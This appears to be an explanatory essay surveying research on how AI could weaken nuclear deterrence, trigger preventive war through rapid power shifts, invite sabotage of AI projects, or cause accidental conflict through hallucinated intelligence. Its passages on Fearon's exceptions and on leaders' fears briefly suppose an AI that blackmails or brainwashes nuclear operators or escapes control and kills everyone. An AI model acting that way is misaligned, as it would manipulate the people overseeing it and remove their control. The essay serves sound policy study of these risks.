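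Searchers simulate many paths a submarine might have taken, then adjust the probability of each as new signals arrive, a method Finabel (2026) describes as Bayesian search. AI could help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. Suppose a navy divides the ocean into 10 million cells, ten of which contain a missile submarine. If its sensors wrongly flag one empty cell in a thousand, it gets about 10,000 false alarms. Adding a second, equally accurate type of sensor would cut these to about ten, provided its errors were independent of the first's. But a decoy that fooled both sensors would undo much of this gain. Finabel adds that passive sonar, which only listens, cannot reliably tell missile submarines from other submarines.

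Pruet and colleagues apply their tenfold acceleration of research to undersea sensing and suppose it begins by 2030. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one went to sea, detection science would already be fifty years ahead of where it was once expected to be when that submarine retired. This is a thought experiment about the speed of research, and faster research helps only if submarines give off a signal that some sensor could pick up.

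*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) suggests some ways to find submarines. Radar satellites could look for the wakes that moving submarines leave on the surface. Other satellites could use pulses of light to detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow them. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026), however, examines quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI, and finds that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, and only gradually. Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. But if Pruet and colleagues are right about the pace of research, several decades of progress could happen in a few years. The disagreement is partly about whether research or physics is the main limit on detecting submarines.

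China is already trying to make the sea more transparent. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* (Graham and Singer) describes a five-layer network stretching from the seabed to space. In testimony to a US commission on China, Horowitz (2026) warned that public information about this programme is limited, so conclusions about it must be tentative. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) notes that the same technology can also protect submarines from forces hunting them. Russia and China generally keep their missile submarines near home, where they are easier to protect this way.

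One side can gain a temporary advantage, as the United States did during the Cold War. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. In Winter-Levy's view, this tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike.

### Tracking mobile launchers

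Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, which can hide in tunnels or under bridges. An attacker has to find each truck and hit it before it moves too far. If a truck travels at speed v, and a time t passes between the last sighting and the strike, it could be anywhere in a circle with an area of

π × (v × t)².

A target moving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 2,800 square kilometres after a delay of 30 minutes, or about 310 after ten minutes. Roads and terrain would make the real areas smaller. AI could shorten the delay by sorting through satellite images much faster than human analysts. Most published models assume that the attacker bombards the remaining area with nuclear warheads, so an attacker would need far fewer warheads if the area were smaller. Pimpale adds that missiles fired on low trajectories from submarines could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten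 minutes.

The defender can also benefit, because doubling the truck's speed quadruples the area. Lalwani mentions other countermeasures, such as netting over roads, decoy trucks and, in a crisis, attacks on the satellites. Netting and decoys don't require advanced AI, so a country far behind in AI could still use them.

### Missile defence

A missile defence against a large attack would have to detect the launches, track perhaps hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell real warheads from decoys, and hit them, all within about 30 minutes. AI could improve the tracking and sorting. But rivals can hide what their decoys look like, or stage misleading missile tests to corrupt the data an AI system would learn from. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on defences that might stop North Korea's missiles but could not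 stop Russia's.

Pimpale thinks AI could make missile defense cheaper than attack. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the country building the shield will run out of money first. But if AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000, and a rival without that AI still pays $1 million per missile, stopping a missile costs a tenth as much as building one.

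The example requires interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper, but Pimpale forecasts that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. That would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. Even a tenfold reduction looks hard to reach. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale uses, research and administration make up about half to two-thirds of spending. If AI made both free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production and parts. Pimpale's evidence for this is that a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 when its physical components may cost only a few thousand.

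### Interfering with command systems

An attacker might prevent nuclear retaliation without destroying the weapons, by stopping the order to fire from reaching them. The American system for controlling nuclear forces has more than 150 parts, including warning satellites, radars, command centres and communication links. Cyberattacks that use AI might blind some of the satellites and radars or block a message. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems, but finds the defences against them the hardest to assess.

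Fearon points out that disabling communications would work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender recovered. Governments can also "air-gap" their systems, keeping them physically disconnected from outside networks. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system, Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically. Even Pimpale thinks an outright takeover by hackers is unlikely and expects AI to cause confusion and delay instead.

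### Fearon's reply

Fearon concludes that AI is unlikely to produce either a reliable disarming strike or a near-perfect defence. To disarm a well-prepared rival, an attacker would have to carry out thousands of uncertain steps almost simultaneously, against an opponent who could add more decoys. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining all the necessary sensor data may be computationally intractable for any machine.

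A rival that feared a first strike or a missile shield could also hide its weapons on the seabed or in remote orbits, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities along drug-trafficking routes. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop. If missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, countries could move them into large lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy navies could not follow.

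The attacker could not realistically test its plan either. Suppose it has to destroy 200 separately hidden warheads, and the outcome for each is independent. If it has a 99.9% chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying them all is about 82%. If the chance for each is actually 99%, the chance of destroying them all falls to about 13%. The attacker would have no good way to tell which figure was right, because it couldn't rehearse against the enemy's real forces, and a simulation could be wrong about the things the enemy keeps secret. Fearon contrasts such an attack with air traffic control, which is also complex but runs every day.

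Fearon allows for exceptions. An AI system that could brainwash or blackmail the people who run a nuclear command system would defeat air-gapping, though he says nuclear weapons might not be among the five biggest problems in that case. He also accepts that AI could make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed against a country that did nothing to adapt. He expects a country facing this threat to strengthen its forces, at some cost and with some danger, and thinks a premeditated attack in the meantime is unlikely.

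### Time to adapt

Most of these countermeasures work only if the threatened country has time to build them. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, argues that a nuclear deterrent only buys time, and that a state without comparable AI could not strengthen its forces quickly enough to keep up. Winter-Levy also thinks it matters most whether AI creates a military advantage faster than rivals can adapt. Rivals would see an ocean filling up with sensors or a missile shield under construction, but they might not notice that better software was finding their launchers in data the attacker had already collected. An intelligence explosion would make rivals more likely to fall behind in this way, although armed forces would still need time to test the new system and trust it.

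Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define superintelligence if, by hypothesis, we cannot currently conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. They compare people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them.

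This is a good reason not to treat the probability as zero, but it doesn't show that the probability is high. Fearon's argument about testing also still mostly holds, because it depends on what an attacker could know before launching, not on which weapon the attacker uses. A superintelligence might find a way to be confident that an attack would work without testing it, but leaders would then have to risk their cities on reasoning they probably couldn't check.

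### What leaders believe

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same collection as Fearon, argues that stability depends more on what decision-makers believe and expect about AI than on how fast it advances. For example, a president whose AI system had located every Chinese weapon might not believe that it had, and so might never use the advantage. A government might also wrongly believe that a rival was about to neutralise its deterrent, and consider attacking the rival's AI programme.

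A state's doubts about its second-strike capability can be dangerous even if its weapons would survive an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect states that fear losing their weapons to move towards hair-trigger alert and take ambiguous warnings more seriously. Horowitz (2026), in the *Texas National Security Review*, suggests that states with less confidence in their second strike are more likely to bring AI into their forces in dangerous ways.

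These beliefs could change long before anyone builds a working system. Pimpale expects major powers to enlarge their arsenals and shorten decision times if they merely come to think AI may weaken their deterrents. China, for example, could see a new constellation of American radar satellites but could not easily tell how well its software recognised missile trucks, and might start building more launchers anyway.

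## When does a shift in power lead to war, and would AI cause one?

Most changes in relative power happen without a war. Political scientists have two main explanations for the exceptions, which differ on which side attacks. In power transition theory, a rising state fights to replace the leader, while in commitment problem theory, a declining state fights while it still can. If the United States used AI to pull far ahead of China, war would become less likely according to the first theory and more likely according to the second.

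### Power transition theory

A. F. K. Organski set out power transition theory in his 1958 textbook *World Politics*. He saw international politics as a pyramid, with a dominant state at the top, a few great powers below it and weaker states further down. A rising power that is content with this order has little reason to fight over it, but a dissatisfied one may fight once it is strong enough to have a chance of winning. Organski therefore thought war was most likely when a dissatisfied challenger was about as strong as the dominant state, and he expected the weaker side to start it.

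Organski thought peace was safest when the leading country was much stronger than its dissatisfied rivals. Many people assume instead that an even balance keeps the peace, because neither side can be sure of winning. On Organski's view, AI would be most dangerous if it helped China draw level with the United States, and then only if China's leaders disliked the existing order enough to fight over it.

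### The commitment problem

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from a puzzle about why wars happen at all. War is costly, so there should always be a peaceful deal that both sides prefer. An online essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, illustrates this with two imaginary countries, Strongland and Weakville. Suppose Strongland has an 80% chance of winning a war over land worth 100, and the war would cost each country 10. Strongland can expect 80 − 10 = 70 from fighting, and Weakville 20 − 10 = 10. Both would be better off with any division that gives Strongland more than 70 but less than 90.

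Fearon gives two main reasons why rational governments might fight anyway. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and a motive to mislead the other. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about 50% if it attacked immediately. Japan knew its own army better and had excellent intelligence on Russia's, but it couldn't prove its strength without revealing how it planned to win. AI could create the same difficulty, because a government that demonstrated a new cyberweapon to impress its rival would also show the rival which flaw to fix.

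The other reason is the commitment problem, which arises because a rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength. As Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, the rising state would like to promise restraint and the declining state would like to accept, but both know the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant. The declining state may then start a preventive war, even though neither side has misjudged the other's strength or intentions.

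In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of Russia's army. Even if Russia never attacked, a stronger Russia could pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which Germany and Austria-Hungary feared would destabilise the Austro-Hungarian Empire. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced that promise. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. But the fear did make them more willing to risk war.

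### How large a shift is too large?

Fearon turns this argument into a model. In each period, two states divide something worth 1. A period lasts until either state can demand a new division. The rising state makes a demand, and the declining state accepts it or fights. The winner of a war takes everything from then on.

Let p1 be the rising state's chance of winning a war now and p2 its chance later. Let c be the declining state's cost of war, and let δ (between 0 and 1) be the weight it puts on a benefit one period away compared with the same benefit today. The declining state attacks if

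δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)².

Suppose δ = 0.9, p1 = 0.5 and c = 2. Owning everything forever is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 to the declining state. If it waits, it can get at most 1 in the first period. After that, the rising state will demand as much as it can without provoking a war, which is p2 + c(1 − δ), or p2 + 0.2. All the later periods together count nine times as much as the first.

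| Rising state's later chance of winning (p2) | Its later demand | Most that waiting can be worth to the declining state | Value of fighting now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.75 | 1 + 9 × 0.25 = 3.25 | 3 | Peace |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 + 9 × 0.20 = 2.80 | 3 | War |

The formula gives the same answers. Its right side is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02. Its left side is −0.005 when p2 is 0.55 and 0.04 when p2 is 0.6. The two sides are equal when p2 is about 0.578, so with these numbers a rise of eight percentage points in one period is enough to cause a war.

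Raising the cost of war moves the tipping point surprisingly little at first. If c rises to 3, the tipping point moves only to about 0.589. A higher cost makes fighting now less attractive, but it also lets the rising state demand more later.

Once c reaches 4, however, no shift leads to war. Fighting now is then worth 5 − 4 = 1. Waiting is also worth at least 1, because the rising state can offer everything in the first period and cannot leave its rival with less than nothing afterwards. Even conceding everything later is therefore at least as good as fighting now, and it is better if c is above 4. (The formula no longer applies once the rising state is already demanding everything, since it cannot demand more.)

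A nuclear war would do far more damage than this, so the model seems to imply that a nuclear-armed state would let a rival eclipse it. But the worst possible outcome in the model is getting nothing, and leaders may think subjugation is much worse than that. Suppose the declining state's leaders value each period of subjugation at −1, and the rising state would be certain to win a later war. With c still at 4, yielding is worth 1 − 9 = −8. Fighting now gives them an even chance of 10 or −10, minus c, which averages −4, so war is again the better choice.

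Real leaders might well think this way. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, another online essay, suggests that national pride could make leaders very reluctant to give up sovereignty, either because they feel it themselves or because they fear looking unpatriotic. Leaders who thought a rival's superintelligence would end their state, or escape control and kill everyone, would have an even stronger reason to fight.

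### Speed and the cost of fighting

Powell (2006) generalises the argument. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by avoiding a war. In Powell's version of the preventive war model, fighting permanently destroys a fraction d of whatever the states are dividing. If both states are patient, war follows when

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning. If war would destroy a tenth of the stakes, an increase of more than about 11 percentage points causes one. If it would destroy a fifth, the increase has to exceed 25 points. And if the two sides start out evenly matched and war would destroy a third of the stakes, even a rise to certain victory is not enough. The cost of war matters more here than in Fearon's model because the damage continues forever.

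The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose war would destroy a tenth of the stakes and a country's chance of winning rises by 40 percentage points. If the rise takes one year, it exceeds the 11-point limit. If it takes eight years, the chance rises by five points a year, which is below the limit, and the two countries can adjust their bargain as they go. A challenger that overtakes the leader through 14 years of faster growth is therefore less dangerous than one that might do so in a few months through an intelligence explosion.

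Powell finds the same mechanism in two other situations. When each side would gain a large advantage by striking first, a state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which shifts power to the opponent. A state can also weaken itself by making concessions. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because, in Fearon's account, it expected Stalin to use them to press for more.

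Powell also describes how the cost of deterring a rival might lead a state to attack even if it isn't losing its lead. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". An endless and very expensive AI race could similarly tempt a state to attack. But Eisenhower seriously considered the argument for attacking and did not do so.

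Shifts large enough to satisfy these formulas are unusual. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) describe large, rapid economic shifts as exceedingly rare. In earlier work they argued that dangerous shifts usually come from military investments, such as a nuclear weapons programme. Because a government chooses whether to invest, a rival that sees the investment coming may be able to deter it by threatening to attack. War is more likely when the rival cannot tell whether the investment is taking place.

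The theory does not easily explain what a war would achieve, since a loser that isn't destroyed can recover and start rising again. States could also bargain over the cause of the shift. Fearon notes that a rising state can have reason to give away some of its new strength to avoid an attack, and that European powers that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains. A country leading in AI might similarly share chips or models, though AI capability is harder to measure out than land.

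### The historical record

Organski and Jacek Kugler tested power transition theory in *The War Ledger* (1980) by comparing pairs of leading states between 1860 and 1975, using gross national product to measure power. They found no wars when one state was clearly stronger, or when the two were roughly equal and neither was overtaking the other. War followed in five of the ten cases in which one state was overtaking the other. This evidence suggests that a major war requires one state to be overtaking another, but that overtaking does not make war inevitable.

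Ten cases are very few, and they are not independent, because several of the pairs fought in the same world wars. Critics also object to the choice of contenders, because Organski and Kugler left the United States out of the central contest until 1945, so their count omits its peaceful overtaking of Britain.

In *Destined for War* (2017), the political scientist Graham Allison gives a longer list of 16 cases over 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and finds that 12 of them ended in war. He calls this danger the "Thucydides Trap", after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta.

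Several of Allison's cases are debatable. He includes Japan's war with the United States, although Japan's economy was several times smaller in 1941 and was not about to overtake America's. He also includes Germany's peaceful rise since 1990, which hardly looks like an attempt to displace Britain and France by force. Removing both leaves 11 wars in 14 cases, about the same proportion as before. The choice of cases is a more serious problem. A list of important rivalries will probably include too many that ended in war, because historians write about those.

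Experts disagree about which wars count as hegemonic. Randall Schweller defines them as wars that concentrate power again and produce new global leadership, and he counts four. His list includes the Second World War but not the First, which is one of the most studied examples in the literature on power transitions. Xinru Ma and David Kang, in *Beyond Power Transitions* (2024), point out that nearly all of the cases in that literature are European and come from after the 1820s. They reviewed articles in leading journals and found none about an East Asian case from before the late 19th century. This gap matters because people mostly use the theory to predict what China will do.

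A war that follows a power shift may also have had other causes. Richard Ned Lebow and Benjamin Valentino complain that supporters of power transition theory have seldom tried to show that leaders acted from the motives the theory gives them. Scholars have a similar dispute about preventive war. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but the political scientist Jack Levy argues that fear of decline is rarely enough to cause a war by itself.

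Michael Beckley, who studies great-power rivalry, thinks that rising states are most dangerous when they realise they will never catch up. Examples include the outbreak of the Second World War and Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. If Beckley is right, a policy that convinced China it had permanently lost the AI race could provoke the aggression the policy was meant to prevent.

Allison's count of 12 wars in 16 cases doesn't mean there is a 75% chance of war between the United States and China. The two cases that began after 1945 both stayed peaceful, and nuclear weapons may be part of the reason, though two cases are too few to prove it. The record is evidence that rapid changes in power are dangerous, but it is weaker evidence of how dangerous they are.

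### Would a superintelligence project invite attack?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race to superintelligence. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments are rational, care most about survival, and understand what superintelligence would mean. They argue that if both are true, China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was finished.

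An adversary might begin with cyberattacks or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories, rather than nuclear weapons, and hope that the United States would limit its response because it also feared a nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman call this a preemptive attack. Most scholars would call it preventive, since "preemptive" usually means striking just before an enemy does.

They see three ways a country could race without running this risk. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but that would contradict the assumption that governments understand the stakes. The project might remain secret, though one on this scale would be very hard to hide. Or the rivals might think they could win the race themselves. A close race might remain peaceful, but only until one side thought it had lost.

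This is a strong reply to anyone who believes both assumptions, but Katzke and Futerman do not try to prove either. If advanced AI left nuclear deterrence intact, as Fearon expects, a rival would have less to fear and less reason to attack. If AI improved gradually, other countries could keep up. The argument also depends on the attack working. Destroying a large data centre would slow a project, but copies of the model and the people who built it could survive elsewhere.

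Governments have attacked weapons programmes before. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. These cases suggest that governments are willing to attack a programme when they think they can bear the retaliation. An attack on American or Chinese data centres would be much riskier, unless the attacker expected to remain hidden.

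### What would leaders have to believe?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash) develops a framework of the variables that affect the risk of preventive war and applies it to AGI. In *Import AI 430* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concludes from this RAND research that the AI race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. He sees this as a trap for anyone who advises governments, because telling leaders how much AI could change the world may make them readier to attack a rival, but keeping them uninformed seems crazy.

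A leader could rationally start a war over a shift in power that would probably never happen. In the example above, with c at 2, suppose a government thinks its rival might soon be certain to win any war, but that otherwise the two will stay evenly matched. Fighting now is worth 3. Waiting is worth at most 3.7 if they stay evenly matched, and 1 if the rival gets its decisive lead. War becomes the better choice once the government thinks the chance of such a lead is above about 26%, though the exact figure depends on invented numbers.

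Mueller argued in a 2025 RAND paper, whose abstract appears in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, that uncertainty about AGI can either raise or dampen the pressure for preventive action. A president who cannot tell how close a rival is to AGI might attack to be safe, or might hesitate to start a catastrophic war over a technology that might disappoint.

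It is unclear whether China's leaders hold the beliefs that would make an attack tempting. IAPS expects China to follow American AI development closely, and doubts that American projects are secure enough to prevent this. It also reports that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. Such doubts could make China less likely to attack early, but if they are wrong, China might suddenly discover that it was far behind.

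China might also prefer not to attack even if it expected the United States to reach AGI first. In the collection from Perry World House and RAND, Mueller suggests that China could let American companies do the expensive work, steal or copy the results, and try to use them better. Chinese leaders with this plan would want American laboratories to keep running. Mueller adds that they might doubt whether Washington could control an AGI owned by a private company.

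In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025), Burdette, Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak assess six ways AI could lead to a major war, including changes in the balance of power and preventive attacks by states that fear such changes. They judge such a war to be unlikely. Mueller's chapter in the Perry World House and RAND collection helps explain why. AI would have to give leaders a new motive to fight, such as insecurity or overconfidence, and deterrence would then have to fail. Deterrence usually works, since wars between states are rare even though rivalries are common.

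This is a good argument against assuming that fear leads straight to war, but it applies less to small attacks. Leaders who are careful to avoid a major war can still risk sabotage, especially if they think nobody can prove who did it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the standoff between countries that each have second-strike capability. Under MAIM, a state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could start with covert cyberattacks that degrade training and go as far as physical attacks on data centres.

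Rivals would have reason to sabotage an AI project whether they feared a loss of control or domination by the winner. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes the leading AI powers' situation. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments state clearly how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and make them more transparent to other governments.

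MAIM is a way around the commitment problem. Rivals stop the rising state from becoming dominant, so it does not have to promise restraint after it becomes so. Debs and Monteiro's work suggests this could succeed if the rival can see the project and its threat to attack it is believable, because the rising state then has little reason to begin and no attack takes place.

A government may find it hard to tell which AI projects are bids for domination. Companies use the same kinds of chips and data centres to train commercial models as they would to train a superintelligence, so the government would have to decide when ordinary progress had become such a bid. It might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. A developer that feared sabotage would also have a reason to hide its work and spread it over more sites, which would make both mistakes more likely.

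Sabotage might not delay a project for long either. Suppose China is a year behind, and each successful cyberattack delays the United States by three months. China would need four successful attacks just to catch up, and American security would probably improve after the first. If covert attacks stopped working, China would have to choose between giving up and using missiles.

The analogy with nuclear deterrence also fails for retaliation. In a nuclear war both sides lose their cities, but if two countries sabotage each other's AI projects, the one that is behind has less to lose. Mueller compares that country to a chess player who is happy to trade a rook for the opponent's queen. Threatening to retaliate in kind would therefore do little to deter it, and the leading country would have to threaten something worse, which its rival might not believe.

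Even the location of data centres involves a trade-off. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep them away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, but this also makes them more tempting targets. In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Mueller mentions placing possible targets near civilians as a way to make retaliation more believable.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects the idea that great powers should enforce limits on AI by threatening to attack each other, and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Its approach avoids the risk that a threat meant to prevent war will start one. But restraint brings back the commitment problem, because each government still has to believe that the other won't secretly continue development. MAIM's advantage is that it does not require trust, but it does require each side to judge the other's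 projects correctly.

### Three ways to avert an attack

In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Mueller describes three strategies for discouraging preventive attacks on AI. A country can protect its AI industry so well that an attack looks pointless, threaten to punish any attacker, or make peace more attractive.

Protection includes guarding data centres, hiding important facilities, and keeping enough spare capacity to recover. These measures are expensive and can slow AI development. They may also achieve little if some weak points remain, because an attacker can choose between laboratories, power plants, chip factories, software and people. Mueller also counts attacks on the enemy's offensive weapons as protection, though they could start the war he is trying to prevent. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026)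 favours resilience, which protects a country without threatening anyone.

The threat of punishment works best against large attacks. The United States would know who had launched missiles at its data centres, and the attacker would have to worry about nuclear retaliation. But a cyberattack, sabotage or an assassination might be impossible to trace. Mueller thinks attacks that are small enough to hide may also do less damage. Governments can draw red lines to make their threats clearer, but an opponent may then feel safe doing anything just short of those lines.

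To make peace more attractive, countries could share technology, let others inspect their work, or deliberately leave their AI industry vulnerable to attack. Mueller has doubts about the last option. American AI is spread across many private companies with a lot of spare capacity, so making it vulnerable enough to reassure China would be difficult, and a country cannot get the full benefits of both protection and vulnerability. Promises of future benefits also face the commitment problem, so Mueller recommends benefits that continue only as long as both sides behave well.

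One of Mueller's less demanding suggestions is that whichever country is ahead should avoid exaggerating what AGI will do for its military power. But AI companies have a commercial interest in exaggerating it, and the American government has little influence over them. Katzke and Futerman cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in 2024 wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Chinese planners can read such statements and have no reason to assume they are only marketing.

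### Taiwan's chip plants

American AI depends on Taiwan's chips, so the dispute over the island, which began long before modern AI, now also affects which country will lead in AI. It resembles Powell's case of states bargaining over something that is itself a source of power. If China gained control of Taiwan's chip plants, the United States would have to worry about what China would demand next, as Finland did with Stalin.

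This danger appears limited under Powell's formula. If a war over Taiwan would destroy a fifth of what the two countries were competing for, control of the plants would have to change the chance of winning a later conflict by more than 25 percentage points to make war unavoidable. A shift that large seems unlikely if AI's military effects are gradual, but more plausible if AI chips decide who gets superintelligence first.

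China could not count on capturing working chip factories. Fighting could easily ruin them, and they depend on foreign machines, supplies and software, and on engineers who might leave. An invasion would therefore be a poor way for China to acquire chips, though it might be an effective way to deny them to the United States.

China might be tempted by denial if it were losing the race. American export controls already restrict its access to the best chips, so destroying the plants might hurt American AI more than Chinese AI, as in Mueller's trade of a rook for a queen. But it would also do enormous damage to the rest of the world economy, including China's, which is a strong reason to doubt that China would attack for the sake of AI alone.

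A war over Taiwan could also begin for other reasons and then spread to the two sides' AI industries. In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Mueller notes that either side might attack the other's AI industry during such a war to weaken its opponent or force concessions. It would be misleading to say that AI caused this war, though AI would have made it more destructive.

Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more of its advanced chips at home, to protect American AI from a blockade or invasion of Taiwan. But if Beijing thinks American dependence on Taiwanese chips makes Washington more likely to defend the island, reducing that dependence could make an invasion look less risky. And if China expects to lose leverage once the new factories open, it might have a reason to act before then.

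### The case for peaceful change

*Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026) argues that the distribution of power between the United States and China can change without a major war. Its main precedent is the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet Union collapsed and the United States became the only superpower. The Soviet Union still had thousands of nuclear weapons, but it did not fight a great-power war to save its position. This shows that declining states do not always fight, although the Soviet decline owed a lot to internal problems that a war with the United States could not have solved.

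They expect rivalry today to be more like a tug-of-war than a fight between gladiators. Nuclear weapons make total war unattractive, and modern conventional weapons tend to favour defenders. Before 1914, by contrast, many European leaders believed a quick attack could win. Smaller countries also have more room to refuse to join either side, and great powers can compete through tariffs, sanctions, export controls and international institutions. He and his colleagues note that China has so far defended many existing institutions while trying to build new ones. In Organski's terms, that makes it at most a partly dissatisfied challenger.

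They say proxy wars, cyberattacks and regional conflicts could continue, and they do not rule out a large war over Taiwan. They also warn that tariffs and technology restrictions are weakening the economic ties that may have discouraged war in the past.

Their optimism about AI depends on it spreading quickly. They accept that a foolproof offensive weapon held by one great power could change the situation, but think this unlikely in the near term because advanced technologies spread so fast. An intelligence explosion is the clearest way they could be wrong. With slower progress, rivals would probably have time to adjust their bargains.

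## How could AI start a war or cause another disaster by mistake?

An inadvertent war, unlike a preventive one, starts without a government deciding to fight. Computers came close to causing one long before modern AI. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live warning system. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more than five and told his superiors it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably triggered it.

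In both cases, people were in control, but the tool they were using was wrong. AI can fail in the same way, without acting against its operators' wishes. People may take its false outputs as fact or have less time to check them. Automated systems on opposing sides may react to each other, and governments may find it harder to tell what a rival intends.

### False outputs taken as fact

Language models sometimes produce false statements that read as fluently as true ones, which engineers call hallucination. Fortune (2024) reported that the CIA's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, thought analysts should treat such a model like a "crazy, drunk friend", who may have real insight but also makes things up. Thousands of analysts across the 18 American intelligence agencies were already using a CIA model called Osiris to summarise public and commercial data.

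Newer models hallucinate less, but a low error rate still produces many errors if enough people use the tool. If analysts write 10,000 reports a day with AI and one in 10,000 contains a serious fabrication, that is about one a day. Most will concern things nobody acts on, but in wartime some will identify a target.

Better models can also make people careless. Suppose a model gets 10% of answers wrong and its users, who have learned to distrust it, catch nine out of ten errors. Then 1% of its answers are errors that nobody notices. If the model improves and gets only 2% wrong, but its users relax and catch only three out of ten errors, unnoticed errors rise to 1.4% of answers. Psychologists call this excessive trust in machines "automation bias".

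### The Chinese ship

CNN described a near miss of this kind on 18 September 2026 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Lillis and Cohen (2026), an intelligence report circulated across the American military that spring, during the war with Iran, identifying a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

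*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises CNN's account of how the mistake happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI format this answer as a standard intelligence report, which apparently made it look like conventional intelligence.

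The military prepared to intercept and board the ship. Officials looked more closely at the report only just before the planned operation. They discovered that the analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had got the cargo wrong, and they called the operation off. A late human check prevented the boarding, but people had also written the request, accepted the chatbot's answer and passed it on.

The account rests on four anonymous sources, who do not all support every detail. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces the relevant passage. All four sources described the plans to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and one of those two and another source said military planes were in the air. The most dramatic statements, that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war", come from one person.

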